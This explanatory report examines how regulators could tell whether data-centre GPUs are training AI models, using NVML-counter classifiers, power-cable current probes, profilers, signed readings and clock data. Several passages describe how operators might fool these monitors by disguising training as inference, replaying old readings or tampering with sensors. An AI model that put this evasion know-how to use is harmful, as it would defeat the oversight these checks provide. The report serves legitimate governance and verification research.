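
There were 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work. The training runs included image classifiers, language models of up to 70 billion weights split across several GPUs, and light fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs, almost half. Most of the inference runs used language models. The other work was a mixture of scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, graphics, video processing and idling.

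The classifier's input is a list of 166 numbers, called features, calculated from a window of readings. Thirteen summary statistics for each of the nine signals, such as the mean, the spread and the highest value, make up 117 of them. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself a set time earlier. Rahman and Tajdari calculated these for utilisation, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, its autocorrelation at ten seconds is high. The other 34 features include ratios between signals, the growth of memory use, and the share of time the GPU spends idle.

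The version meant for deployment makes its decision in two stages, each with its own random forest:

1. The first forest separates AI work from everything else, using all the features. Absolute levels are helpful here, since AI work tends to fill a lot of memory and draw high power for long periods.
2. The second forest separates training from inference, and sees no absolute levels of memory, power or clock speed. It has to rely on the shape of the signals, their rhythm and how they vary.

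Dropping the levels is meant to stop the second forest from learning facts about particular chips, such as the wattage of an A100 in training. It also makes it harder to disguise a workload by matching the power level of another kind of work. The two-stage design also avoids labeling a window non-AI just because the probability of AI work is split between training and inference. A single forest with three labels would make this mistake if it gave a window a probability of 0.33 for training, 0.32 for inference and 0.35 for non-AI work, since the total for AI work is 0.65.

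Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a simple rule based on the roofline could distinguish training from inference. They ran 286 inference configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the signals over time.

The type of classifier matters less than whether it can combine signals. On 30-second windows, a random forest was 98.2% accurate and another tree-based method was 98.1% accurate. Logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, reached only 89.8%. So the meaning of one reading often depends on the others. High power might indicate one thing when memory use is steady and another when it is growing, and a weighted sum cannot represent that difference.

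### How accurate it is, and on what

The 98.2% comes from cross-validation. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the forest was never tested on a run that was also in its training data. On held-out runs, it detected 98.9% of the training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. These figures appear to come from a single forest that separates training from everything else, and the paper does not clearly report them for the two-stage version.

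The paper presents the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised and the test covered 1,396, so it must have included hundreds of disguised runs. In a separate test on undisguised work, the classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on a type of workload missing from its examples. That figure is probably the better guide to a data centre, where a verifier will not have examples of every workload.

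Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2 and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more. A five-second window contains only five values of each signal, too few to show much rhythm. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the signals' levels and their changes over a few seconds, at least in the single-forest version.

A classifier that relies on absolute counter levels may do poorly on unfamiliar hardware, and its accuracy depends heavily on which chips it is trained and tested on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on one data-centre GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. When they trained it on a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre GPU, accuracy was often below 50%, which is about chance level. Rules that the forest learns on a small card can be wrong for a large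 one. For instance, an A100 draws as much power when idle as many laptops do under heavy load.

The classifier did much better when trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, scoring 100% on eight of the nine models and more than 99% on the B200. A regulator could therefore train one classifier on a varied collection of chips and use it on a new model. But the test did not hold out any programs, and many of those run on the ninth GPU had presumably also run on the others. The near-perfect scores are therefore evidence about familiar programs on a new chip, and new software on a new chip would be a harder test.

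On kinds of disguised training it had not seen before, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average and 43% of the time in the worst case. The average falls to 92.2% if it includes operators who had studied the classifier. The same two researchers designed the disguises and the classifier, and they expect real operators to try methods that the researchers did not think of.

They argue that energy will remain a useful clue even then, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. But NVML does not count tokens, and a GPU that processes three times as many tokens in prefill can do as much arithmetic as one that is training. A verifier can therefore rely on energy to tell the two apart only if it can establish by other means how many tokens the GPU processed.

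The tests also covered a narrow range of work compared with a real data centre. The largest machine had eight GPUs, whereas large training runs connect thousands. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that the traffic between GPUs during such training helps the classifier, but that traffic mostly travels over a separate link, NVLink, which none of the nine readings measures. The classifier can detect only indirect effects of the traffic, such as pauses in power. The tests also did not cover inference for many users at once, which most commercial AI data centres spend much of their time on. The classifier's false-alarm rate on that work is therefore unknown, and in such a data centre it would matter more than any other figure in the paper.

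### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier gives one verdict on each. It flags about 99 of the 100 training GPUs, given its detection rate of 98.9%, and about 303 of the other 9,900, given its false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Roughly one in four of the 402 flags is correct.

The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, is

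precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of GPUs that are training, known as the base rate. The detector is the same in every row of this table, and only p changes:

| GPUs training, of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
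| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, which is possible because training made up more than half of their runs, as in the first row. A data centre licensed only for inference should be closer to the last row.

Copos and Peisert were aware of this problem, which statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. They expected it to affect their method less, because 10 to 50 applications make up most of the work at many supercomputing centres, and a classifier can learn to recognise each one. An AI data centre that rents GPUs to the public does not have such a short list of applications.

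The verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. If errors were independent from one window to the next, requiring three flags would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.0306³, or about 0.003%. The verifier would then expect 0.3 false alarms among the 9,900 GPUs that are not training and would still catch about 97 of the 100 that are, so almost every alarm would be correct.

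But many errors will not be independent from one window to the next. An inference service with a rhythm like that of training will resemble training in every window. Suppose 2% of the permitted GPUs run such work and are flagged every time, while the others are flagged at random in about 1.1% of windows. The overall false-alarm rate is still 3.06%. Requiring three flags in a row removes practically all the random errors, but 198 permitted GPUs would still be flagged, and only about a third of the alarms would be correct. Requiring 30 or even 300 flags in a row would not raise that share.

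Repetition can therefore correct false alarms caused by noise, but not those that occur because the classifier consistently misclassifies some permitted work. The published rates don't show how much of the 3.06% comes from each cause. Finding out would require counting how many separate runs and programs produced the false alarms.

The classifier gives a probability of training along with each verdict, so a verifier can also raise the threshold for flagging a GPU. If one GPU in a hundred is training, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be right, and to about 0.11% for nine in ten to be right. Raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate. The acceptable balance depends on what happens after a flag. One correct flag in four may be good enough if the next step is a quick question to the operator, but probably not if it is a visit by inspectors.

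It also helps that a large training run occupies many GPUs at once. A hundred neighbouring GPUs flagged within the same minute are better evidence than a hundred flags scattered over the building and the day. This evidence is limited, though, because a big inference service also runs the same software on many neighbouring GPUs and would make the classifier err on all of them together.

### What a profiler adds

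NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a profiler that programmers use to find out why their code is slow, also provides much more detailed measurements. It can count the operations performed and the bytes moved by each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. *Wave*, a system whose code sept-usc published on GitHub with a 2026 conference paper, uses these counts to check a model's size.

Wave checks whether a cloud service that promises answers from a large model is using a smaller one, which might save it money. The number of bytes that the GPU loads for each token during decode is closely related to the size of the model. Wave profiles the generation of two tokens and searches for a model below the promised size that would produce the same counter readings. If it finds one, the promise may be false, and if it doesn't, the service is probably keeping its promise. The code includes tests with GPT-2,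 Llama and Qwen models on three kinds of GPU, with the promised minimum set 25% above or below the true size.

Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave somewhat differently, as a way of recognising families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. They also report that its profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a ten-second job would take 130 to 540 seconds. Much of the delay arises because the chip can keep only a few counts at a time, so the profiler runs each kernel repeatedly to collect them all.

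No operator would accept that slowdown on every request, but a verifier might need to profile only a few. If the profiler examined one request in 10,000, a 5,300% slowdown would add only about 0.5% to total running time. Occasional profiling could therefore be a second test for GPUs that the low-overhead readings have flagged. It would also expose more than those readings do, including the size of the model, which many operators want to keep private.

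### Who handles the reading

The accuracy figures for NVML apply only if the readings are genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when a cloud company monitors customers who rent its GPUs. The company controls the driver and the operating system underneath its customers' programs, and a customer cannot normally change the readings the company sees, so the company can already use NVML to check on customers.

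A government checking the cloud company, or any other operator that runs its own data centre, cannot currently treat NVML readings as independent evidence. A power reading starts as a voltage across a resistor, then passes through the card's firmware, the driver, NVML, a monitoring program and a network before it reaches the verifier. The operator controls most of that chain and could replace the numbers at several points. The readings may still be useful for catching mistakes or checking that the operator's account is consistent.

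Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a trustworthy path would need:

- The monitoring program has to get its readings from a protected part of the GPU, so that the operator's software cannot change them on the way.
- The GPU has to sign the readings with a secret key stored in its hardware. The verifier can then detect any change made after signing.
- The machine has to check the monitoring program before starting it, including the classifier and the code that calculates the features. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

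Signing alone does not prevent an operator from sending an old recording of permitted work, because the old signature is still valid. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a new random number, which the GPU includes in what it signs. An old recording does not contain that number. The third requirement builds on secure boot, in which a computer refuses to start software without an approved signature. In a related technique, attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded so that someone can check it remotely.

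NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had some of these parts since the H100 in 2022. The H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. It can also use its own secret key to sign a report on its firmware and settings that includes a random number from the verifier. That report identifies what the chip has loaded, but doesn't record power, clock speed and memory use over time. The ordinary NVML readings still pass through the driver unsigned. Rahman and Tajdari, writing in mid-2026, treat hardware for protected readings as something yet to be built. Other researchers have proposed putting secure processors beside AI chips, which is one possible way to build it.

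Even a perfect signature would only prove that a number came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it afterwards. Signed readings from the A100 and H100 would still omit three quarters of the chips' power activity. Someone with physical access could also interfere with the sensor before the reading is signed, and hobbyists already modify the sensing circuits of their graphics cards to get around the power limit. A protected path would therefore have to guard against tampering with the card as well as its software.

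Other researchers have looked for timing tests that work even if the chip's own reports are false. A verifier can also avoid relying on those reports by clipping a current probe around the GPU's power cable.

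## Reading the current that flows into one GPU

The current in a GPU's power cable rises and falls with the chip's work, regardless of what the operator's software reports, and anyone who can reach the cable can record it. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded it on one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in version of the H200, to find out how much the current alone reveals about the kind of work the chip is doing. NVIDIA rates the card at up to 600 W, or about 50 amperes at the usual 12 volts.

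### A coil around the cable

The sensor they used is a Rogowski coil. It consists of thin copper wire wound into a long helix on a flexible, non-magnetic core, which the user bends into a loop around the cable. The current in the cable produces a magnetic field around it. When the current changes, the field changes too, and this induces a small voltage in every turn of the helix. The turns are in series, so their voltages add up. Kaczmarek, Ozimek and Cal (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers*, give the total as

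u = −M × di/dt

Here u is the coil's voltage, di/dt is how fast the current is changing, in amperes per second, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape and number of turns. Suppose M is 100 nanohenries and the current rises by 10 amperes in 10 microseconds. Ignoring the sign, the coil produces 0.1 volts for those 10 microseconds. If the same rise takes 10 milliseconds, the voltage is a thousand times smaller but lasts a thousand times longer. A circuit called an integrator adds up the voltage over time, so it recovers the same 10-ampere rise in both cases.

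A steady current produces no voltage in an inductive sensor, because di/dt is zero. Very slow changes are also hard to measure, because their voltage is smaller than the integrator's own errors. An integrator that never reset would add up those errors without limit, so designers make it gradually discard past input. *Current Sensor Integration Issues with Wide-Bandgap Power Converters*, a review of current sensors, calls the inability to detect steady current perhaps the greatest disadvantage of inductive sensors. It also describes them as the only way to measure high-frequency currents without cutting into the circuit.

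Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to frequencies between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. If its lower limit works like a simple filter, its output after a sudden jump in current drops to about a third within 5 milliseconds and is practically zero after 25. A swing that repeats once a second, as the steps of many training runs do, appears at only about 3% of its true size. The probe therefore records how the current fluctuates around its average, and can't distinguish a steady draw of 200 W from one of 400 W. The strength of those fluctuations can still rise and fall with each training step, so the rhythm of training can still be visible in the probe's output.

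The lowest frequency that can be measured depends on the probe. Micsig, its manufacturer, sells another model in the same series that works down to 2 Hz and is built for currents of up to 6,000 amperes. A clamp with a Hall sensor can also measure steady current, because it responds to the magnetic field itself instead of its changes, but it often works only up to some kilohertz. A verifier who wants both the average current and its rapid changes might need two sensors.

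The probe also misses any current that reaches the card through its motherboard slot. The PCIe standard limits the slot to 75 W, so at the full 600 W most of the power must still come through the cable. Kimpson points out that the probe has no voltage channel, so it measures current rather than power. The supply voltage is nearly constant, so this probably matters little for recognising patterns, but it would matter for calculating total energy.

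The reading depends on how the user fits the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp put it around all the positive wires of the power cable. If they had enclosed the return wires too, the equal and opposite currents would have cancelled and the probe would have shown almost nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that an off-centre wire also changes the reading; with flexible coils, the error is typically 1 to 3%. More turns make a coil more sensitive but distort high frequencies. The electronics can add more error than the coil. In earlier tests that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe, a coil that was accurate to within 1% on its own was off by more than 5% above 500 Hz once connected to its signal conditioner. For one probe in a laboratory, such an error is the same in every recording, but a verifier with thousands of probes would have to make sure that they all respond alike.

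### Why the verifier can own the probe

The coil's main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to install software or grant access to the driver. The measurement goes from the coil to the verifier's own recorder without passing through the operator's machine. Micsig's coil is about 1.6 millimetres thick, clips around the cable and has almost no effect on the current.

NVML readings pass through that machine. A researcher who worked on the NVML classifier therefore plans to add hardware sensors, according to the Manifund funding proposal *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help against an operator who replays readings from permitted work.

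Someone who wants to fool the probe has to change the current itself, which usually means changing how the GPU does its work and losing some speed. But the verifier has to get into the building, attach the probe and make sure nobody moves it, feeds it a false signal or runs a second cable. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring, tamper-resistant equipment and rules that permit it.

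The verifier also loses the variety of the NVML readings, because the probe provides only one signal. However, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded that signal almost ten million times a second.

### Seventeen language models on one card

They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, each five seconds long. The work included seventeen open language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights, among them versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Fifteen are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Each model did four kinds of work:

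- inference;
- full fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model and changes all its weights;
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the existing weights alone and trains a small set of added ones;
- gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before one weight update.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time so that leftovers from the previous run would not affect the result. That makes 680 recordings, three quarters of which are of training. Another 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, ten each. One of these workloads is an idle GPU, and most of the others repeat a single operation, such as sorting numbers, copying memory, filling a histogram or multiplying matrices.

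For each model, the inference and training recordings used the same batch size, usually eight texts of 512 tokens each. The inference recordings covered only prefill, which is very similar to the forward pass of training. This made the test hard in one respect, because the detector could not rely on differences in batch size or on the low arithmetic rate of decode. It had to distinguish training by its backward pass or weight update.

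### Thirty numbers without a scale

A five-second recording contains almost 50 million samples. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe its spectrum. A spectrum represents the recording as a sum of smooth oscillations and gives the strength of the oscillation at each frequency. For example, a GPU that repeats an operation 200 times a second adds to the spectrum at 200 Hz and usually at multiples of 200 Hz.

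The remaining numbers describe the envelope, which is the strength of the fluctuations over time. Gargiulo and Kulp calculated it by dividing the recording into 2-millisecond frames and taking the root mean square of the current in each, which is the square root of the average of the squared samples.

| Features | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands | 14 | share of the spectral power in each band, from 20 Hz into the megahertz range |
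| Shape of the spectrum | 4 | its centre, its spread, its lopsidedness and how evenly the power is distributed |
| Frequency limits | 2 | frequencies below which 85% and 95% of the power lies |
| Low and high ends | 2 | share of the power below 2 kHz and above 200 kHz |
| Unevenness of the envelope | 2 | its spread relative to its mean, and its peak relative to its typical size |
| Rhythm of the envelope | 3 | how often it repeats, how closely, and how fast the resemblance fades |
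| Quiet and active stretches | 3 | time spent quiet, length of active stretches within a cycle, and how often the signal switches |

None of these features depends on the signal's size. Suppose 90 units of spectral power lie below 2 kHz and 10 lie above it, so the share below is 0.9. A probe that reads twice as high gives 360 and 40 units, because power grows with the square of the signal, but the share is still 0.9. A calibration error that scales all frequencies equally therefore doesn't change the features. The detector also can't learn to identify training by a certain number of amperes, a rule that would be unlikely to hold on another chip.

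The drawback of removing the signal's size is that the noise of an idle GPU counts as much as the strong signal of a busy one. The detector then has to recognise idling from the character of the noise, which depends partly on the recording equipment. Idle recordings made with different equipment may therefore not be comparable.

The classifier is a two-stage random forest like the one in the NVML study. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested it by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all the recordings of a model together so that each test used models missing from the training data. They repeated this with four divisions of the data and two random starting points, and averaged the results.

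The average accuracy was 97% and the macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955. Labeling every recording "training" would give an accuracy of 54.8%, because 510 of the 930 recordings are of training. The NVML classifier's 98.2% is not directly comparable, because it comes from different workloads and the simpler task of detecting whether a GPU is training.

An accuracy of 97% means about 32 wrong verdicts in 930 recordings. With one verdict every five seconds, monitoring a GPU would produce a wrong one roughly every two and a half minutes if its work were as hard to classify as these recordings. A test model left out of the training data could still have a close relative in it, since three of the seventeen models are Qwen3 models of different sizes.

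### Where the information lies

Before choosing a sampling rate, Gargiulo and Kulp made a trial recording at 100 million samples a second and found little of interest above 1 MHz. In the main recordings, frequencies above 20 kHz held only 0.41% of the spectral power during the forward pass, 0.45% during the backward pass, 1.47% during the optimizer update and 0.39% during inference. These are medians over 510 recordings. Kimpson found a similar result in new recordings, where 99.3% of the variance of a training trace lay below 20 kHz.

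The current flowing into a GPU varies little at frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second, even though the GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. This is probably due in part to the power circuitry on the card. Its capacitors supply very short bursts of current, and the cable only has to refill them, which smooths the signal. The structure of the work also matters, because a neural network repeats similar operations in every layer, and each layer takes milliseconds when a batch contains thousands of tokens.

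As a rough estimate, a forward pass over 4,096 tokens takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ operations in a model with eight billion weights and 32 layers. At half the card's 16-bit peak of roughly 835 trillion operations per second, the pass takes 0.16 seconds, so the card processes about 200 layers a second. The backward pass requires twice the arithmetic in each layer, which lowers the rate to about 100 layers a second. In Gargiulo and Kulp's spectra, the four phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. These layer rates may be one reason, although Gargiulo and Kulp do not identify a cause.

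The optimizer update is easier to explain, because memory bandwidth limits it and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. For eight billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, reading the weights and gradients and writing the new weights moves 48 billion bytes, which takes at least 10 milliseconds at the card's full memory speed. If the chip also reads and writes two running averages for each weight, the minimum is about 23 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes together take about half a second in this example, so the update is a small part of each step.

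The weight update appears in the recordings as a short dip, during which the current fluctuates less than in the passes before and after it. The signal's power during the dip is concentrated at low frequencies. The average current probably falls as well, but a probe that doesn't measure steady current can't confirm this. Inference has no weight update, so a regular dip of this kind is strong evidence of training.

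### A test for the dip

The 30 features summarise all five seconds, and an event of 20 milliseconds occupies less than half a percent of that. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the event itself. It uses a finer envelope, e, with one value for every half millisecond, or about 10,000 values per recording. A rolling mean then averages 40 neighbouring values, which cover 20 milliseconds. The depth of the deepest dip is

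depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms mean) / (median of e)

Suppose the envelope has a median of 4.0 amperes and drops to 1.2 amperes for 25 milliseconds during an optimizer update. At least one 20-millisecond stretch lies entirely within the update, so the lowest mean is 1.2 amperes and the depth is 1 − 1.2/4.0 = 0.70. In a recording without an update, the lowest mean might be 3.8 amperes, so the depth would be 0.05. Because of the averaging, very short interruptions barely change the depth. If the envelope drops to zero for a single half millisecond and is otherwise 4.0 amperes, the lowest mean is 39 × 4.0/40 = 3.9 amperes and the depth is 0.025.

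A pause in inference can also produce a deep dip. If the GPU is idle for 30 milliseconds, the envelope may drop to 0.2 amperes, a depth of 0.95. The test therefore also requires more than half of the spectral power around the deepest point to lie below 10 kHz. An optimizer update meets this condition, but the signal of an idle GPU usually does not, because it consists mainly of high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, which may come from the circuits that convert the supply voltage.

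If the second forest labels a recording as inference but the dip meets both conditions, the test changes the label to training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth as low as they could without relabelling any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings. That depth was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on which recordings the forests were trained on.

Choosing the threshold this way guarantees that the test adds no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but not on new ones. When Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold on one part of the recordings and checked it on the rest, the test did add some. The collection has 420 inference and non-AI recordings. Even if the test raised no false alarms on that many new recordings, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, which could mean five false alarms an hour for each GPU.

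The dip test helps most when an operator is trying to hide training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested forests on four ways of disguising training as inference, each time using forests that had learned from the other three. Without the dip test, the forests detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases and 48 to 88% in the fourth. Adding the dip test raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%.

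### Slower recorders do nearly as well

A probe that takes ten million two-byte samples a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day for a single GPU. Processing that much data for thousands of GPUs would itself be a large computing job. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore reduced the sampling rate of their recordings in steps and repeated the test at each rate. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so they also dropped the features for bands above that limit, which left 24 of the 30 features at the slowest rate.

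| Samples per second | Highest frequency | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 4.9 MHz | 0.966 | 0.955 |
| 4,883,000 | 2.4 MHz | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| 2,441,000 | 1.2 MHz | 0.966 | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 610 kHz | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| 610,000 | 305 kHz | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| 305,000 | 153 kHz | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| 153,000 | 76 kHz | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 0.921 | 0.901 |
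| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 0.946 | 0.928 |

The slowest recordings contain 1/256 as much data as the fastest, and accuracy falls by only two percentage points, though errors rise from about 32 to about 50 per 930 recordings. Accuracy is lower at 76,000 samples a second than at half that rate, so differences of a point or two may well be chance.

At 38,000 samples a second, recording one GPU produces about 6.6 gigabytes a day, which an inexpensive recorder can handle. A slower recording may also expose less of what the operator wants to keep secret. But even this rate is thousands of times faster than the GPU's own power readings. The table doesn't show how well the method would work at ten samples a second, which is too slow to capture the layer rhythms.

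A slow recorder needs a filter in front of it to remove frequencies too high for it to represent. Otherwise they appear in the recording as false lower frequencies, which is called aliasing. Kimpson recorded about 200,000 samples a second without such a filter and estimated that the false signal was at most 0.32% of the true signal's variance during training. When the GPU was idle, the true signal was weak, and the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong. Two recorders with different filters might therefore give nearly the same readings during training but different ones when the GPU is idle.

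### What the recordings left out

All of these results come from one card. Gargiulo and Kulp hope the patterns will carry over to other hardware because the NVML classifier worked on several kinds of GPU. That is some encouragement, but the classifier used a different signal. The current in the cable depends on the card's voltage converters and capacitors as well as on the chip, so another card design could smooth the signal differently. Two cards of the same model may also differ, and a test with one card can't show by how much.

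The inference recordings also contain no decode, which takes up most of the time in a typical answer. Decode is memory-bound, like the optimizer update, and its current might look like a very long dip or something else. Inference in a real service is also irregular, because requests arrive at different times and have different lengths, whereas every workload in the collection ran continuously in a loop. The non-AI work was narrow as well. Single operations are a poor guide to what a weather simulation or a film renderer looks like, because such programs combine many operations in their own patterns.

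Gargiulo and Kulp's most favourable choice was to make sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three models, they reduced the number of small batches per update so that a whole cycle would fit into five seconds. A step in a large training run can easily take longer. If a step takes 30 seconds and the update takes 0.1 seconds, the chance that a randomly placed five-second window contains a complete update is (5 − 0.1)/30, or about 16%. The other windows contain only forward and backward passes, perhaps with pauses while the GPUs exchange data.

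A detector might still recognise training from the backward pass, but the published accuracy does not measure how often it would. Lengthening the window to a little over 30 seconds would ensure that it always contains an update in this example. But the dip would be an even smaller part of the recording, so the verifier would depend more on the test that looks for it directly. Large runs also split a model among many GPUs, and each GPU may then update only its own share of the weights, which shortens the dip.

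### The same forests on new recordings

Kimpson, whose own method for checking declared work needs no examples of training, also tested the forests on new recordings. These came from the same model of card and type of probe, but the neural network was much smaller. It had 168 million weights, and the smallest model in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection had about 24 times as many.

Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from the published traces. One learned only from the 930 ordinary recordings, and the other also learned from the recordings of disguised training. On Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, the rebuilt classifier was somewhat weaker than the original, with an accuracy of 0.908 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.891, compared with the reported 0.97 and 0.955. Kimpson used 25 features and about 200,000 samples a second. The lower sampling rate is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gargiulo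 and Kulp still had an accuracy of about 0.95 to 0.96 at similar rates. The different set of features may explain part of it.

The share of five-second windows that each version labelled as training was as follows.

| Actual work | Learned from ordinary recordings | Also learned from disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

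Both versions did well in the first two rows. They recognised the training of a much smaller model and did not label decode as training, although they had no examples of decode to learn from. But the version that was better prepared for dishonest operators labelled every window of legitimate prefill as training, while the other did so in about 4 of 170 windows.

The errors on prefill are surprising, because prefill was the only kind of inference in the published recordings. The extra examples probably caused them. Those examples show training that resembles inference, and a forest that learns to classify such signals as training will also misclassify some real inference. This apparently caused few errors on Gargiulo and Kulp's models. Kimpson's prefill must have fallen on the training side of the new boundary, perhaps because the model was so small or because the recording equipment had no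 filter. The comparison can't separate these causes.

Kimpson also made 300 new recordings following the published design and trained a new classifier on them. Its macro-averaged F1 was 0.933 on groups of workloads missing from its training data, close to the original result, so the design works when someone else applies it. But with a threshold set from recordings of permitted work, this classifier, too, labelled all of Kimpson's prefill as training, even though its training data included no disguised training. A good score on held-out models therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on workloads that differ in some other way.

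How much this would matter in practice depends on how a data centre organises its inference. On a GPU that switches between prefill and decode many times a second, a five-second window contains a mixture of the two, which neither study tested. Some large services run prefill on separate GPUs, and a GPU doing only prefill would set off about 17 false flags an hour with the first version and 720 with the second. A verifier could not have predicted from the published scores which rate to expect, and could find out only by recording the operator's permitted work and running the detector on it before relying on its verdicts.

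## Clock speed, timing tests and memory traffic

Prefill and training can look alike in the supply current but differ in, for example, how much memory they occupy and how much data they move. A verifier who measures several of these properties at once has a better chance of telling the two workloads apart. Most of the measurements come from the GPU's own counters, so they are only as trustworthy as its power readings. Timing how fast a GPU completes a set task avoids the counters but has other problems.

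### What the clock shows

A data-centre GPU has separate clocks for its arithmetic cores and main memory. The memory clock normally stays at its rated speed, even when the operator locks the core clock, as Ma and colleagues note. It therefore reveals little about the workload. The core clock reveals more, because the governor changes it with the load and lowers it when the chip reaches a limit.

Kimpson and colleagues gave their A100 different amounts of work in ten-second windows and left it idle for the rest of each window. The median clock speed was 1,275 MHz when the GPU was busy for 30% of the window and 1,410 MHz when it was busy for 78%. The lowest and highest speeds were the same in every window, so the extra work changed only how long the GPU spent at each speed.

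When a GPU is at its power limit, its core clock also depends on how it divides power between the cores and memory. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) ran a 64-bit matrix multiplication benchmark on power-capped H100s and H200s. The benchmark used all the power the cap allowed, so the power reading hardly varied, but the core clock fell as the memory drew more power. The H200's faster memory left less power for its cores, which made it slightly slower than the H100 under the same cap. A falling clock at constant power may therefore indicate heavier memory traffic, although operand values that take more energy to process also lower the clock.

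Clock speed is less useful when the chip is below its power limit, because the driver then keeps it at the default. If the operator locks the core clock, the reading stays the same for nearly any workload.

The same training job can run at different clock speeds. *Chopper* (2025) compared two versions of a program that splits a language model's weights among several GPUs during training. With the newer version, the average core clock was about 25% higher at nearly the same power, although the model and the main GPU routines had not changed. The paper's tentative explanation is that the newer version uses memory more predictably, which steadies the memory's power draw and leaves room for a higher clock. A detector that learned the typical clock speed of training from the old version could fail after a routine software update.

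The clock is probably more valuable for interpreting a power reading. Voltage follows the clock, so a verifier who knows the clock speed also knows the voltage. *GreenLLM* (2025), which adjusts clock speeds to save energy in language-model services, treats voltage as roughly proportional to frequency. Under that approximation, the energy per operation grows with the square of the clock speed, so raising the clock from 1,275 to 1,410 MHz increases it by 22%. Knowing the clock speed would remove the factor of about 1.5 that Kimpson and colleagues allow for the unknown voltage.

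Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to determine the clock speed: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock all clocks by policy, or a sensor outside the chip could pick up the clock signal. They consider none of these ready for use. The sensor might be an antenna beside the rack, since a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches and at multiples of that frequency. They propose this as future work and have not tried it. Earlier researchers measured magnetic emissions from a GPU's power circuits, which is encouraging but is not the same as reading the clock.

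A radio receiver could easily distinguish 1,275 from 1,410 MHz. It would probably be harder to pick out one GPU in a metal rack where dozens of others radiate at nearly the same frequencies.

### When the clock depends on the data

Because operand values affect a chip's power, they can also affect its clock speed. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella et al., 2022) showed that this creates a security problem on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. A processor might, for example, run at a different speed when repeatedly adding 2022 and 23823 than when repeatedly adding 2022 and 24436.

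Programmers had long protected encryption software by making it constant-time, meaning that it takes the same number of clock ticks whatever the secret key is. But the time in seconds is the number of ticks divided by the clock frequency. Three billion ticks take 1 second at 3.00 GHz and 1.0033 seconds at 2.99 GHz. If the key affects the power draw and the power draw affects the clock frequency, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the program's replies over a network.

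Wang and colleagues used this to extract complete keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption method that was then a candidate for a US standard. The attacker sent specially chosen messages and needed no power readings. Their website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that they confirmed the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD chips, and that Intel's advisory lists all Intel processors as affected. Intel told BleepingComputer that the leak occurs when the system reaches a power or current limit. According to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022), the countermeasures slowed Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions of SIKE by 5% and 11%.

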